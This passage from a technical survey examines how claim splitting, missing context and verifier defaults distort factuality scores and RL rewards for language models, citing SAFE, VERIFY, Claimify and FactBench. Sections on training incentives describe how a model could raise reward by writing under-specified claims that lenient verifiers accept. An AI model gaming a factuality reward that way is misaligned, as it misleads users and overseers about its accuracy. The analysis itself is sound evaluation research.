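Gunjal and Durrett argue that a claim can be "too atomic" to check, and they propose a slightly larger unit, the molecular fact. It has to meet two criteria. Let $x$ be the prompt, $r$ the answer, $c$ an extracted claim and $I(c \mid x, r)$ what the claim means in its original place. The first criterion, decontextuality, requires the rewritten claim $m$ to have exactly that meaning when it stands alone. Usually several rewrites do. The second criterion, minimality, chooses among this set $\mathcal{M}$:

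$$m^{*} = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left|\mathcal{E}(m)\right|$$

where $\mathcal{E}(m)$ is the set of documents that fully support $m$. The best rewrite is the one that the most documents can confirm. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is enough to identify her. Adding her date of birth and her club would identify her too, but then a document about the right woman would fail to support the claim if it didn't mention her birthday.

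The formula describes an ideal, since nobody can count all the documents that support a claim. It also can't rank rewrites of a false claim, because no document should support any accurate rewrite, so they all score zero.

Gunjal and Durrett use two calls to GPT-4 Turbo. In the first call, the model identifies the main subject of the claim and decides, from its own knowledge, whether several people or things share that name. If so, it picks a type of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession or year of birth. A claim about Charles Osgood needs such a detail because several people have that name, while a claim about J. Robert Oppenheimer does not. In the second call, the model takes the detail from the answer and adds it to the claim. The method assumes that a claim contains only one ambiguous name.

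Gunjal and Durrett tested two simpler rewriting prompts on 812 claims from ChatGPT answers to see how much damage extra context can do. One prompt, from SAFE, restricts what the model may add, and the other is looser. A typical rewrite turned "The album was released in 2018" into a claim that the compilation album "Blackpink in Your Area" came out in 2018. For each rewrite that added a second fact, such as the album being a compilation, a model wrote an artificial article that supported everything in the answer except that fact. Gunjal and Durrett then checked whether the original claim passed against the article while the rewritten one failed.

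This happened for 3.94% of all claims with SAFE's prompt and 13.42% with the looser one. The researchers inspected these cases and judged that 43.8% and 72.5% of them, respectively, did contain too much added detail. Multiplying the rates gives about 1.7% of all claims for SAFE's prompt and 9.7% for the looser one, so the prompt's wording strongly affects how often rewriting adds too much. Real evidence would cause fewer failures, because the articles used here were written to leave out the added detail.

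Wanner and colleagues studied splitting and rewriting together and found that the order matters. In their example, a sentence whose one error is placing Tarantino in 1930s cinema gets a different score under each procedure. Splitting alone produces three claims. The verifier supports the claims that he was a director and that he was highly influential in directing, but not the third. Adding context to each claim after splitting puts "1930s" in all three, and the verifier supports none. Adding context to the sentence before splitting it produces four claims, and the verifier supports three. One of these is that Tarantino is an American filmmaker, which the system also extracts from the previous sentence, so the answer gets credit for it twice.

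Their proposed solution, DnDScore, gives the verifier both versions. The verifier has to judge the short claim and use the rewritten claim only to understand it. They tested this on existing biographies by 12 language models, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model from 2023 as the verifier:

| What the verifier judged | What it got as context | Claims supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short claims | None | 33.0% |
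| Claims split first, then rewritten | None | 46.0% |
| Claims split from a rewritten sentence | None | 44.6% |
| Short claims | The original sentence | 41.5% |
| Short claims | The rewritten claim | 46.4% |
| Claims split from a rewritten sentence | The rewritten sentence | 61.5% |

The biographies were identical in every row, but the highest score is nearly double the lowest. The researchers also tried a method that produces the short and rewritten claims in one call. With it, the verifier judged 35.9% of the short claims to be supported, 47.7% of the rewritten ones, and 51.6% of the short claims when it saw the rewritten ones as context.

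When Wanner and colleagues used DnDScore instead of judging short claims alone, 16.5% of claims changed from false to true and only 0.48% from true to false. They conclude that context makes true claims easier to confirm. That is plausible, because a verifier can hardly confirm "She has appeared in several television series" without knowing who she is. But the context in the prompt usually contains the statement being judged, and a small model might label a claim true just because the context states it. This would also change labels from false to true. Wanner and colleagues report no accuracy against human labels, so their results don't show which score is right.

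Rewriting can also add false information. One rewrite in the study gave the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera another wrestler's real name, and the true claim that he began a wrestling career then failed verification. DnDScore handled this case correctly. In another case, the claim "Prince Daniel is a member of the Swedish royal family" failed on its own but passed after the rewriter called him a sibling of Prince Carl Philip. Daniel is Carl Philip's brother-in-law, so the verifier accepted a false detail along with the true claim.

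Metropolitansky and Larson measured how often extractors add or change something in this way by using GPT-4o to check whether each extracted claim followed from the question and the surrounding text. By this measure, 89.1% of the claims from Wanner and colleagues' one-call method followed from the text and question, compared with 96.6% for SAFE and 99.2% for VeriScore. In the errors they inspected, the extractor had most often used outside knowledge or drawn an invalid inference. For instance, an answer mentioned that some critics disliked the Eiffel Tower, and the extracted claim placed these critics at the 1889 World's Fair.

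### Ambiguity that the context cannot settle

The methods described so far always produce a rewrite, even when the answer can be read in two ways. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, can instead discard the ambiguous sentence. It works in three stages. First, a language model drops sentences with nothing verifiable in them and trims the rest. For example, it cuts "mind blowing speeds" from a sentence about a star that spins at up to 600 rotations per second. The second stage deals with ambiguity, and the third splits what remains into claims.

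In the second stage, the model looks for words with an unclear reference, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows two readings. For example, one answer contains the phrase "the announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi". Taniguchi may have announced the winner, or he may have designed the winning project. The model decides whether a group of readers would probably agree on one reading, given the question and the preceding sentences. If so, it writes out that reading. Otherwise, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. The model makes this decision three times, and Claimify keeps the sentence if at least two of the attempts resolve its meaning.

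Claimify discarded 2.4% to 5.4% of sentences in this way, depending on the model. It also puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so readers can see what the original sentence didn't state. However, it often overlooks missing dates. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no phrase with two meanings, so Claimify keeps it, even though whether it is true depends on the period. Metropolitansky and Larson chose not to discard such sentences because many texts have no dates, and too little would be left to check.

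They also think that asking people whether a claim has enough context is too subjective, so they test instead whether the missing context changes the verdict. "The court helped secure Bush's presidency" doesn't say which court, but this hardly matters, because the rest of the claim mentions the halted Florida recount, which points to only one. For each extracted claim, a model writes a second version with all the context that the question and answer provide. The system searches for evidence on each version separately, and a verifier judges both versions. The verifier also judges whether the evidence for the short version supports the full one.

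There are seven possible outcomes. The shares are for Claimify with Google Search:

| Outcome | Counts as | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The claim already has all its context | Good | 16.3% |
| Both versions pass, and the short version's evidence supports the full one | Good | 47.6% |
| Both versions pass, but the short version's evidence does not support the full one | Bad | 7.9% |
| The full version fails on its own evidence but passes on the short version's | Good | 5.8% |
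| Only the short version passes | Bad | 6.5% |
| Only the full version passes | Bad | 5.0% |
| Neither version passes | Good | 10.8% |

In the third outcome, a claim gets the correct label for the wrong reason. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence that calls Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. The extracted claim "Miller has been described as an architect" could be labeled true because a search finds John Miller, who designs buildings.

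The test used answers from Microsoft Copilot, and GPT-4o extracted and judged the claims. With Google Search, 80.6% of Claimify's outcomes were good, compared with 78.2% to 78.4% for SAFE, VeriScore, and the one-call method from Wanner and colleagues. With Bing, Claimify reached 80.5% and VeriScore 79.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Despite Claimify's small lead, the four methods had similar results. For each, full context changed the verdict on roughly one claim in eight, counting both outcomes in which only one version passes. With Google, the rate was 11.5% for Claimify and between 11.9% and 13.0% for the others. With Bing, all four were between 12.5% and 13.5%. Some of these changes may have little to do with context, since each version gets its own search and a verifier can judge similar results differently. Running the same claim through the system twice would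 show how many verdicts change by chance, but Metropolitansky and Larson report no such control.

Claimify's lead doesn't seem to come from its second stage, which handles ambiguity. When Metropolitansky and Larson removed that stage, the share of good outcomes with Bing was 80.9%, no worse than before. The stage did slightly raise the share of claims that followed from the text, from 98.3% to 99.0%, and it helped the claims capture the verifiable parts of each sentence and leave out the rest.

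### Leaving the sentence whole

A pipeline can avoid much of this trouble by not splitting sentences. *DeepFact* takes this approach with deep research reports, which are long syntheses of technical literature written by models that use search. The verifier receives each sentence unchanged, together with the entire report. If any part of the sentence is contradicted or inconclusive, the whole sentence takes that label. Keeping sentences whole avoids the noise of claim extraction and is also meant to keep the test sentences compatible with future evaluation methods.

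The verifier, DeepFact-Eval, first reads the report to work out the sentence's context. It then plans several searches, summarizes the documents and looks for specific details in each one, repeating these steps if the evidence is insufficient. It still has to decontextualize the sentence, because search queries need the right names and dates. But it does this with the whole report available, and it never has to judge a sentence fragment.

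On 621 test sentences, DeepFact-Eval reached 83.4% accuracy with GPT-4.1. Four pipelines designed for short claims, including SAFE and VeriScore, reached between 52.5% and 58.5% with the same model. It is hard to tell how much of this gap comes from context, because DeepFact-Eval also searches more thoroughly and reads documents, while the older pipelines rely on search snippets. *DeepFact* attributes much of the difference to evidence that is spread across a document. General research agents used as verifiers scored 68% to 69%, which suggests that better searching alone explains a good part of the gap. Testing DeepFact-Eval without the report would separate the two effects, but the main results don't include that test.

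The benchmark may also favour DeepFact-Eval somewhat. Human experts revised its labels over three rounds by reviewing objections from automatic verifiers, and in two of those rounds the objections came from DeepFact-Eval. On SciFact and Factcheck-Bench, two older datasets made without it, its verdicts matched the published labels 84.6% and 82.0% of the time.

Whole-sentence labels are coarser than claim labels, which matters if they are used to compute a reward. Suppose an answer has ten sentences with three claims each, and four of the sentences each contain one false claim. Precision is 26/30, or 0.87, if the verifier labels claims, but only 6/10, or 0.6, if it labels sentences. And if a sentence contains two errors and the model learns to correct one, the sentence still gets a 0, so the reward doesn't increase.

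Cost is a more immediate obstacle. Checking a sentence using DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 costs $1.16. Checking related sentences together in groups of five reduces this to $0.30 per sentence, with an accuracy of 77.9%, and groups of ten cost $0.21 per sentence, with an accuracy of 76.3%. In reinforcement learning, computing the rewards for a single prompt with four rollouts of 20 sentences each would cost about $93 at $1.16 per sentence, or about $17 at $0.21.

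## How missing context makes labels wrong and distorts the reward

A verifier has to work out what an under-specified claim is about before checking it. If it gets this wrong, its label applies to a different claim from the one in the answer.

### Choosing a reading

Call each thing that the claim could mean a reading. Suppose that the verifier settles on reading $j$ with probability $w_j$, and let $t_j$ be 1 if the claim is true on that reading and 0 if it is false. If the verifier then judges the chosen reading correctly,

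$$\Pr(\text{label}=1)=\sum_j w_j\,t_j$$

The meaning that the answer intended affects this sum only through the weight that the verifier happens to give it.

Take "The company was founded in 2018", from the answer about Zhejiang Huafang Pharmaceutical, and suppose that the rewriting step failed to restore the name. A search returns pages about four other companies (the numbers are invented):

| Company the verifier settles on | Probability | Founded in 2018? |
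| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.4 | Yes |
| Second | 0.3 | No |
| Third | 0.2 | Yes |
| Fourth | 0.1 | No |

The verifier labels the claim correct with probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The label is wrong 40% of the time if Huafang dates from 2018 and 60% of the time if the model made the date up. The claim is equally likely to be labeled correct in both cases, so the label carries no information about whether the model knew the date.

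In practice, the search probably raises this chance. A query built from the claim contains the words "founded in 2018", so the search engine will favour pages about companies founded that year. A verifier that reads the claim loosely, as "some company was founded in 2018", can label it as supported based on any of those pages.

A verifier may also decline to choose. Let $w_0$ be the probability that it settles on no reading, and let $d$ be the label that the claim gets in that case. The formula becomes

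$$\Pr(\text{label}=1)=w_0\,d+\sum_j w_j\,t_j$$

and $d$ is the verifier's default. VERIFY calls such a claim undecidable, which factual precision counts as 0, so its default is 0. Factcheck-GPT, an older pipeline that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compare with it, is more lenient. When its search finds nothing, it relies on what its language model, GPT-3.5, remembers. Factcheck-GPT supported the claim "LLaMA supports multiple input formats". VERIFY labelled it undecidable, which Fatahi Bayat and colleagues defend on the grounds that the supported formats vary between versions of LLaMA.

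Human annotators also settle on one interpretation of a claim. Seo and colleagues describe a test item whose source document and statement use the names "Red Devils" and "United". A model that treated both as names for Manchester United classified the statement as supported by the document. A human annotator who didn't know that both names refer to the club might well have judged otherwise.

### How many labels change when the context returns

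Liu and colleagues tested whether restoring missing context changes a claim's label. Four annotators reviewed 1,168 claims from answers by GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-8B, two to each claim, and completed by hand those that lacked context. The VeriFact verifier, which combines Llama 3.3-70B with Google search snippets, then labelled the original and completed versions as supported, contradicted or undecided. The label changed for 24.9% of the completed claims. Among these, the number of supported claims fell sharply and the number of contradicted ones rose. They conclude that evaluations which ignore incomplete claims overestimate how factual a model is.

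The rise in contradicted claims suggests that missing context had concealed errors in some of the incomplete claims. A verifier needs evidence against a claim to label it contradicted. If the snippets simply didn't mention the detail added to complete a claim, the verifier would usually label it "undecided" instead.

The 24.9% applies only to claims that the annotators completed, and Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,168 those were. Multiplying 24.9% by 12.68%, the share of incomplete claims in their first study, gives a rough estimate for ordinary answers of about 3.2% of all claims, or 0.8 of a claim in an answer of average length.

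That is much lower than the one verdict in eight that changed in Metropolitansky and Larson's test. They added context to every claim that lacked any, including those that most readers would have found clear enough, which explains some of the difference. Both rates include some verdicts that changed by chance. Based on these rates, restoring the context would probably change one to three labels in an answer with 25 claims, and each changed label shifts precision by 4 percentage points.

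### What an undecidable label can mean

A pipeline that can label a unit undecidable still has to turn that label into a number. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' annotators found that 57% of the units VERIFY labeled undecidable were factual. Counting all of these units as 0 is therefore wrong for 57% of them, and counting them all as 1 is wrong for up to 43%.

A fixed label also affects some models more than others, because the factual share of undecidable units varied from 51.0% for Llama 3.1-405B to 68.4% for GPT-4o. If each model produced 20 undecidable units in every 100, scoring them as 0 would deny credit for about 14 true units from GPT-4o and about 10 from Llama. FactBench's hallucination score counts an undecidable unit as half as bad as an unsupported one, a compromise based on the near-even split between factual and non-factual undecidable units.

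The 57/43 split doesn't measure missing context alone. According to Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, the undecidable label also covers information that a web search cannot confirm and plausible combinations of facts that cannot be verified. Liu and colleagues provide a way to see how much the evidence matters. They labelled the same 22,582 claims twice, once with a stored collection of web pages and once with a live Google search:

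| Source of the prompts | Model that wrote the answers | Undecided, stored pages | Undecided, live search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FactBench | Llama 3.1-70B | 28% | 14% |
| FactBench | Qwen 2.5-32B | 38% | 18% |
| Reddit | Llama 3.1-70B | 41% | 22% |
| Reddit | Qwen 2.5-32B | 28% | 15% |

Live search cut the undecided share roughly in half each time. The wording of the claims did not change, so the difference must come from the evidence. The share of supported claims rose by 10 to 16 percentage points and the share of contradicted claims by only 1 to 4, which fits the finding that undecidable claims are true more often than not. A training method that treats every undecidable claim as under-specified would therefore misclassify many claims that only needed a better search.

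### How wording alone moves a score

The default can even change which of two models looks more factual. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues expected Llama 3.1-405B to beat its smaller sibling, Llama 3.1-70B, because earlier work had found larger models more factual. With VERIFY it did worse on all three tiers of FactBench, while Factcheck-GPT put it slightly ahead on two of them:

| Prompts | 70B, VERIFY | 405B, VERIFY | 70B, Factcheck-GPT | 405B, Factcheck-GPT |
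| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 70.1% | 68.6% | 82.8% | 83.8% |
| Moderate | 75.8% | 75.1% | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| Easy | 89.3% | 86.6% | 94.1% | 93.7% |

The 405B model had fewer unsupported units than the 70B model but more undecidable ones. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues read the 30 cases with the widest gap in precision and noticed that the 405B model used more adjectives such as "solid", "exclusive" and "well-known". For example, it called a Debian handbook "a solid foundation", which was undecidable, while the 70B model called the same book a guidebook of Debian basics, which VERIFY supported. A separate classifier rated 9.4% of the 405B model's units as subjective, compared with 7.5% of the 70B model's.

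That difference is 1.9 percentage points. If all the extra subjective units were labeled unsupported, they would be enough to explain the gaps on the Hard and Moderate prompts (1.5 and 0.7 points) but not the gap on the Easy ones (2.7 points). Some subjective units are presumably labeled supported, and the 30 cases were the most extreme ones, so wording is probably only part of the explanation.

A third pipeline, from Liu and colleagues, clearly reverses the order. On 649 of the FactBench prompts, the 405B model scored 78.8% and the 70B model 73.4%. The pipeline uses VERIFY's judging prompt but different extraction and evidence. The comparison may favour the larger model, because the evidence was stored pages gathered while checking the answers of four models, including the 405B model. The three results don't show which Llama model is more factual.

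"Solid" is subjective rather than missing context, but the reading formula still applies if each reading is a possible standard for "solid" instead of a possible company. Training with a verifier like VERIFY would reward a model for dropping such adjectives. This would raise the model's precision without it getting any more facts right, though readers might like the plainer style.

### Ambiguity in the tests that rank verifiers

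Developers choose verifiers partly by their benchmark scores, but benchmarks also contain ambiguous items. Seo and colleagues used a strict filter that removed about 42% of their candidate items, yet 9.1% of the remaining items were ambiguous and another 6.7% had a wrong label.

Seo and colleagues ranked nine verifiers before and after they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items. They used macro F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to the two possible labels. MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained specially for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth:

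| Verifier | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B, reasoning version | 70.8 | 82.9 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, reasoning version | 69.7 | 81.7 |

The other four verifiers kept their ranks, so the effect was limited to models with similar scores. It still matters for training because computing rewards requires a verifier that uses little compute. Someone who relied on the original scores would have thought that a small specialized model outperformed o1. But Seo and colleagues made both changes at once, so their ranking doesn't show how much of MiniCheck's drop is due to ambiguity and how much to wrong labels.

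They also scored the verifiers on the ambiguous items alone, using the original labels. MiniCheck scored highest with 30.9, while Llama 3.1-8B got 13.5 and the much stronger o1 got 9.4. Seo and colleagues suggest that benchmarks differ in how they label ambiguous cases. But all these scores are far below chance, probably largely because of how the items were selected. An item could enter the ambiguous set only if at least one of four strong language models had disagreed with its label and given a convincing reason. Verifiers that reason like those four will disagree with the same labels, so they are almost certain to score badly.

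Comparing verifiers with each other is more useful because it doesn't involve the original labels. The two best verifiers on the cleaned set, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the clear items but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones. So two good verifiers would more often give the same answer different rewards when its claims are ambiguous.

### From wrong labels to a wrong reward

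Let $z$ be 1 if what the answer meant is true and 0 if it is false. Let $a$ be the false-positive rate, the probability that a false claim gets a 1, and $b$ the false-negative rate, the probability that a true claim gets a 0. The expected label is $a$ when $z=0$ and $1-b$ when $z=1$, or in one line

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{label}\mid z]=a+(1-a-b)\,z$$

If these rates are the same for every claim, an answer with true precision $p$ has an expected measured precision of $a+(1-a-b)\,p$.

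The factor $1-a-b$ has a simple meaning in terms of readings. Suppose that the verifier picks the intended reading with probability $w$, and that with probability $s$ it ends up giving a 1 in some other way, whether through a wrong reading or its default. A false claim then gets a 1 with probability $s$, and a true claim gets one with probability $w+s$. So $a=s$, $b=1-w-s$, and

$$1-a-b=w$$

The truth of the claim affects the label only to the extent that the verifier finds the intended meaning. In the four-company example, $w$ is 0 because Huafang is not one of the four.

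Label noise does limited damage when the error rates are the same for every claim. With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$, two answers with true precisions of 0.70 and 0.50 have expected scores of 0.59 and 0.45. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.14, but the better answer still has the higher expected score. The original GRPO formula would undo the shrinking, while Dr. GRPO would just make smaller updates. The order would reverse only if $a+b$ exceeded 1, which would require a verifier worse than random guessing.

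Correctness labels are less reliable for claims that lack context. A verifier may be nearly perfect on "Zhejiang Huafang Pharmaceutical was founded in 2018" and no better than chance on "The company was founded in 2018". An answer's score then depends on how many claims of each kind it contains.

Suppose that answer A has ten specific claims, of which seven are true, and that the verifier labels specific claims perfectly. A's precision is 0.70. Answer B has seven specific claims, of which five are true, and three under-specified ones. If the verifier supports an under-specified claim with probability $q$, B's expected precision is $(5+3q)/10$. If it also labels the three claims independently of each other, the chances are as follows:

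| $q$ | B's expected precision | B beats A | Tie | A beats B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 72.9% | 24.3% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.1% | 2.7% | 97.2% |

For example, at $q=0.5$, B beats A only if all three under-specified claims get a 1, which has a probability of 1/8. B ties A if exactly two of them get a 1, which has a probability of 3/8.

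The table doesn't show B's true precision because that depends on what the three claims meant. If all three are true in context, B's precision is 0.80, and B is the better answer. If all three are false, it is 0.50, and A is better. The verifier is equally likely to mark the claims true in both cases. A lenient verifier with $q=0.9$ therefore ranks the answers correctly 72.9% of the time in the first case but only 2.8% of the time in the second. A strict verifier with $q=0.1$ nearly always ranks them correctly in the second case and almost never does in the first.

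The example also shows what a model could learn from such a reward. Replacing a specific claim that is true with probability $p$ by an under-specified one changes the expected number of supported claims by $q-p$. With a lenient verifier, this raises the expected number whenever the model is less than 90% sure of the specific claim. With a strict one, it nearly always lowers the number, even if the answer makes the under-specified claim's meaning clear to a reader. The model doesn't write the extracted claims, but its style affects how many of them lose their context. The extractor is more likely to drop context when the answer has long runs of pronouns or lists whose heading is far above the items. In Chen and colleagues' reward, under-specified claims accepted by a lenient verifier would count twice, since the term for detail also grows with the number of supported claims.

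### The effect on preference pairs and on groups of rollouts

For DPO, Chen and colleagues keep the two of ten answers with the widest gap in precision, if the gap is more than 0.1. This rule also favours answers whose labels happened to err in opposite directions. Suppose all ten answers are copies of B, with $q=0.5$. The chance that at least two of them differ in measured precision by 0.2 or more is about 94%, so nearly every such prompt would produce a training pair even though the answers are equally good.

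Three doubtful claims out of ten is a high share, however, and two out of 25 is closer to the measured rates. In that case noise alone can produce a gap of at most 0.08, so the threshold rejects every such pair. With three out of 25, the widest possible gap is 0.12, and a set of ten equally good answers would contain a pair that far apart about 53% of the time. The threshold therefore protects reasonably well against noise in long answers with few under-specified claims, but poorly in short answers. It doesn't help when a lenient verifier systematically raises an answer's score, as in the comparison of A and B.

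GRPO has no such threshold, since every rollout counts. Put A and B in a group with two other rollouts that have ten specific claims each, C with six true ones (0.60) and D with eight (0.80). The outcome depends on the labels for B's three under-specified claims:

| Rollout | Reward minus mean, B's three claims all get 1 | Reward minus mean, B's three claims all get 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | −0.025 | +0.050 |
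| B | +0.075 | −0.150 |
| C | −0.125 | −0.050 |
| D | +0.075 | +0.150 |

In the first case, B's reward is 0.80 and the group mean is 0.725. In the second, B's reward is 0.50 and the group mean is 0.65. A's reward is below the mean in the first case and above it in the second, so training makes A less likely in the first and more likely in the second, although A's labels are the same in both.

All the tokens of a rollout share one advantage, so training reinforces B's two false specific claims if its reward happens to be high, and discourages its five true ones if the reward happens to be low.

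The original GRPO formula also magnifies small labeling accidents. Suppose four equally good rollouts each deserve 0.70, but a lucky label raises one of them to 0.80. That rollout is only 0.075 above the group mean, but dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.043 gives it an advantage of about 1.73. Its advantage would be the same if lucky labels had raised it to 1.00. Without the lucky label, all four advantages would have been zero, and the group would have produced no update.

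### Whether the noise averages out

The random part of the labeling error averages out over the many thousands of rollouts used in training. If three claims in a ten-claim answer are each equally likely to be labeled correct or incorrect, chance typically shifts the answer's precision by about 0.09 (one standard deviation). Over 100 such answers, the average shift is typically below 0.01. This noise makes training slower and less stable, but more samples or larger groups reduce it.

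Averaging can't remove the part that depends on $q$. If a share $u$ of an answer's claims is under-specified and the verifier labels the rest correctly, the expected precision is

$$(1-u)\,p+u\,q$$

where $p$ is now the share of true claims among the specific ones. More samples give a better estimate of this number, but it isn't the share of true claims in the answer. In the group of four, B's reward minus the mean averages about +0.05 at $q=0.9$ and −0.13 at $q=0.1$, no matter what its three claims meant. The break-even point is $q=2/3$. Above it, training on many such groups makes answers like B more common, and below it, less common.

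If $q$ happens to equal the share of under-specified claims that are true in context, then B's expected precision equals its true precision, and on average the reward doesn't push the model to write more or fewer of these claims. But the labels still don't depend on whether each claim is true, so the model can't learn from them to get these facts right.

The errors are also correlated across rollouts. Several rollouts for one prompt will often contain the same under-specified sentence. Searching for it usually returns much the same pages, so the verifier tends to interpret it the same way each time. If every rollout in a group contains the sentence and has the same number of claims, the shared error cancels when the formula subtracts the group mean. If only some contain it, those rollouts all receive the same undeserved bonus or penalty.

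These incentives are calculated, not observed in a training run. How strongly a real model would respond to them depends on how easily it can vary the number of under-specified claims in its answers and on the other terms in the reward.

### Why scores come out too high in some studies and too low in others

Liu and colleagues report that missing context makes models look more factual than they are, whereas FactBench's undecidable label makes them look less factual. Other studies also disagree about the direction of the error. In Wanner and colleagues' biographies, adding context changed far more labels from false to true than from true to false, while Metropolitansky and Larson found that the two changes were almost equally common for their own extractor.

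In the formula with the default, the direction of the error depends on whether the verifier notices that something is missing and what it does next. If a claim has lost its condition, like the one about the price of gold, the verifier will take it at face value and may find support for it. A missing name is easier to notice, and a strict verifier will then mark the claim unsupported, even if the answer was right. This may explain why the studies differ, since many of Liu and colleagues' incomplete claims had lost a condition, while claims from biographies mostly lose names.

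The design of each study also limited which errors it could find. Liu and colleagues relabelled incomplete claims regardless of their first label, so they could find errors in both directions. The FactBench annotators checked units that VERIFY had already labelled undecidable. Precision counts undecidable units as 0, so the annotators could only find scores that were too low. Both findings can hold for the same pipeline, and that is nearly the case here because VeriFact took its judging prompt from VERIFY.

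Comparing verifiers on the same claims shows the effect of the default most clearly. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues ran both Factcheck-GPT and VERIFY on the units from their human study. On self-contained units, the lenient Factcheck-GPT agreed with the annotators more often. Its lead shrank to 0.6 percentage points when they added units that were under-specified or otherwise not self-contained, which they take as a sign that VERIFY handles such units well. However, the annotators were told to mark a unit as "Other" if they couldn't determine whether it was factual, and an undecidable verdict from VERIFY also counts as "Other". Some of the agreement between VERIFY and the annotators on these units therefore reflects only their shared default.

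A verifier that labels nearly every unit as supported by default can have high overall accuracy while accepting false claims, because most units are factual. When Fatahi Bayat and colleagues gave equal weight to accuracy on factual units and accuracy on all others, VERIFY outperformed the other methods by an average of 15.7%. In training, accuracy on the units that aren't factual matters most, because a reward can't discourage false claims that the verifier accepts.

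A default can also change with the prompt alone. Seo and colleagues ran the same models with SAFE's instruction and with a prompt that contained nine worked examples. On the roughly 60 items whose source document was incomplete or indirect, the models called the following shares supported:

| Model | SAFE's instruction | Prompt with nine examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 88.1% | 66.7% |
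| o1 | 86.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3% | 40.0% |

These items leave information out of the document rather than the claim, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how the models would treat under-specified claims. If the percentages did apply to such claims, the choice of prompt would determine whether training on the group of four rollouts favours B. With o1 as the verifier and SAFE's instruction, $q$ would be 0.867, above the break-even point of 2/3, and training would favour B on average. With the nine examples, $q$ would be 0.60, and training would discourage B.

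## The FactBench verifiability prompt

A pipeline can keep some unreliable labels out of the reward by testing whether each claim is verifiable before searching for evidence. Liu and Wang include such a test in their training method, CURE. The judge, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, reads one claim at a time, without the question, the other claims or any search results. Its prompt, which Liu and Wang say they adopted from FactBench, is Listing 3 in the appendix of the CURE paper. The share of claims that pass counts towards the reward for the model being trained.

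### The criteria and the worked examples

The prompt lists its criteria under five headings, which amount to the following:

1. Specificity and clarity: the claim identifies everything it refers to and avoids vague terms. A claim about "the war" fails if it doesn't specify which war. An ambiguous or subjective term is still acceptable if it implies a measurable tendency or direction, as "more viable" may do.
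2. Objectivity: the claim doesn't rely on opinions, feelings or evaluative words such as "attractive", "suitable" and "significant", unless it defines them in measurable terms. "More suitable" and "more viable" are acceptable in an objective context, such as an economic or physical one.
3. Factual statement: the claim is about past or present events, conditions or characteristics. It may speculate about the future only if it states a condition.
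4. Conditional scenarios: a claim of the form "if X happened, Y would happen" counts as verifiable, because the judge can assess whether it is consistent and plausible.
5. No subjectivity and no hypotheticals without conditions: this mostly repeats the second and third criteria.

The prompt then gives three worked examples. The first is the claim that the price of gold could drop if the demand for gold jewelry disappeared. It passes because the stated condition lets the judge assess its logic using economic principles. The second, "Gold could be more viable for use in consumer electronics if its price drops", also passes, on the grounds that "more viable" suggests a measurable tendency. The third is the claim that obese people who don't develop metabolic problems can be healthy. It fails because "healthy" is subjective and the claim doesn't define it.

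"Healthy" does not seem less measurable than "viable". Doctors can measure blood pressure, blood sugar and later illness, while the viability of gold depends on what each manufacturer is willing to pay. According to the explanation, the claim also lacks specific conditions, but it covers only people without metabolic problems. Rejecting the claim is defensible because whether it is true depends on what "healthy" means, but that is also a reason to reject the second gold claim.

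None of the three examples contains an unresolved reference, so the prompt addresses missing context only in the wording of its first criterion. The word "if" also appears in both passing claims but not in the failing one. A small judge might pick up this misleading pattern, and Liu and Wang don't test whether theirs does.

### Where the prompt comes from

Listing 3 is not among the seven prompts in the main prompt appendix of the January 2025 version of Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' preprint. Those prompts are for detecting whether a text is in English, classifying users' questions, scoring how useful the questions are, splitting answers into units, rewriting the units, writing search queries and reaching a verdict. An eighth prompt, printed elsewhere in the preprint, is for detecting refusals to answer. One of the seven concerns verifiability, but it applies to users' questions rather than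 to claims. For example, it classes "Who won the last World Cup of football?" as factual and a request for a translation as a different kind of task. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used it to select questions with checkable answers for FactBench, and 45.8% qualified.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues published the conference version in July 2025. It describes the same VERIFY steps as the preprint, and no step has a model judge a claim's verifiability alone before the search. None of the eight prompts printed in the VeriFact paper by Liu and colleagues is Listing 3.

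However, the opening figure of the VeriFact paper shows an answer about gold with the phrase "if the demand for gold as jewelry were to disappear", and the first worked example in Listing 3 uses the same words. Lu Wang is also an author of all three papers, and Xin Liu is an author of both VeriFact and CURE. The prompt therefore probably comes from material that this group at the University of Michigan developed while working on FactBench and VeriFact. The original may be in the appendix of the conference version or in FactBench's code, but this is unconfirmed.

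The uncertainty matters because FactBench's results come from the full VERIFY pipeline, which includes rewriting and searching steps that Listing 3 lacks. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report that VERIFY's results correlate with human judgments at 0.97 for factual units and 0.73 for the others, but those correlations are not evidence about this prompt alone.

### How FactBench handles the same problem

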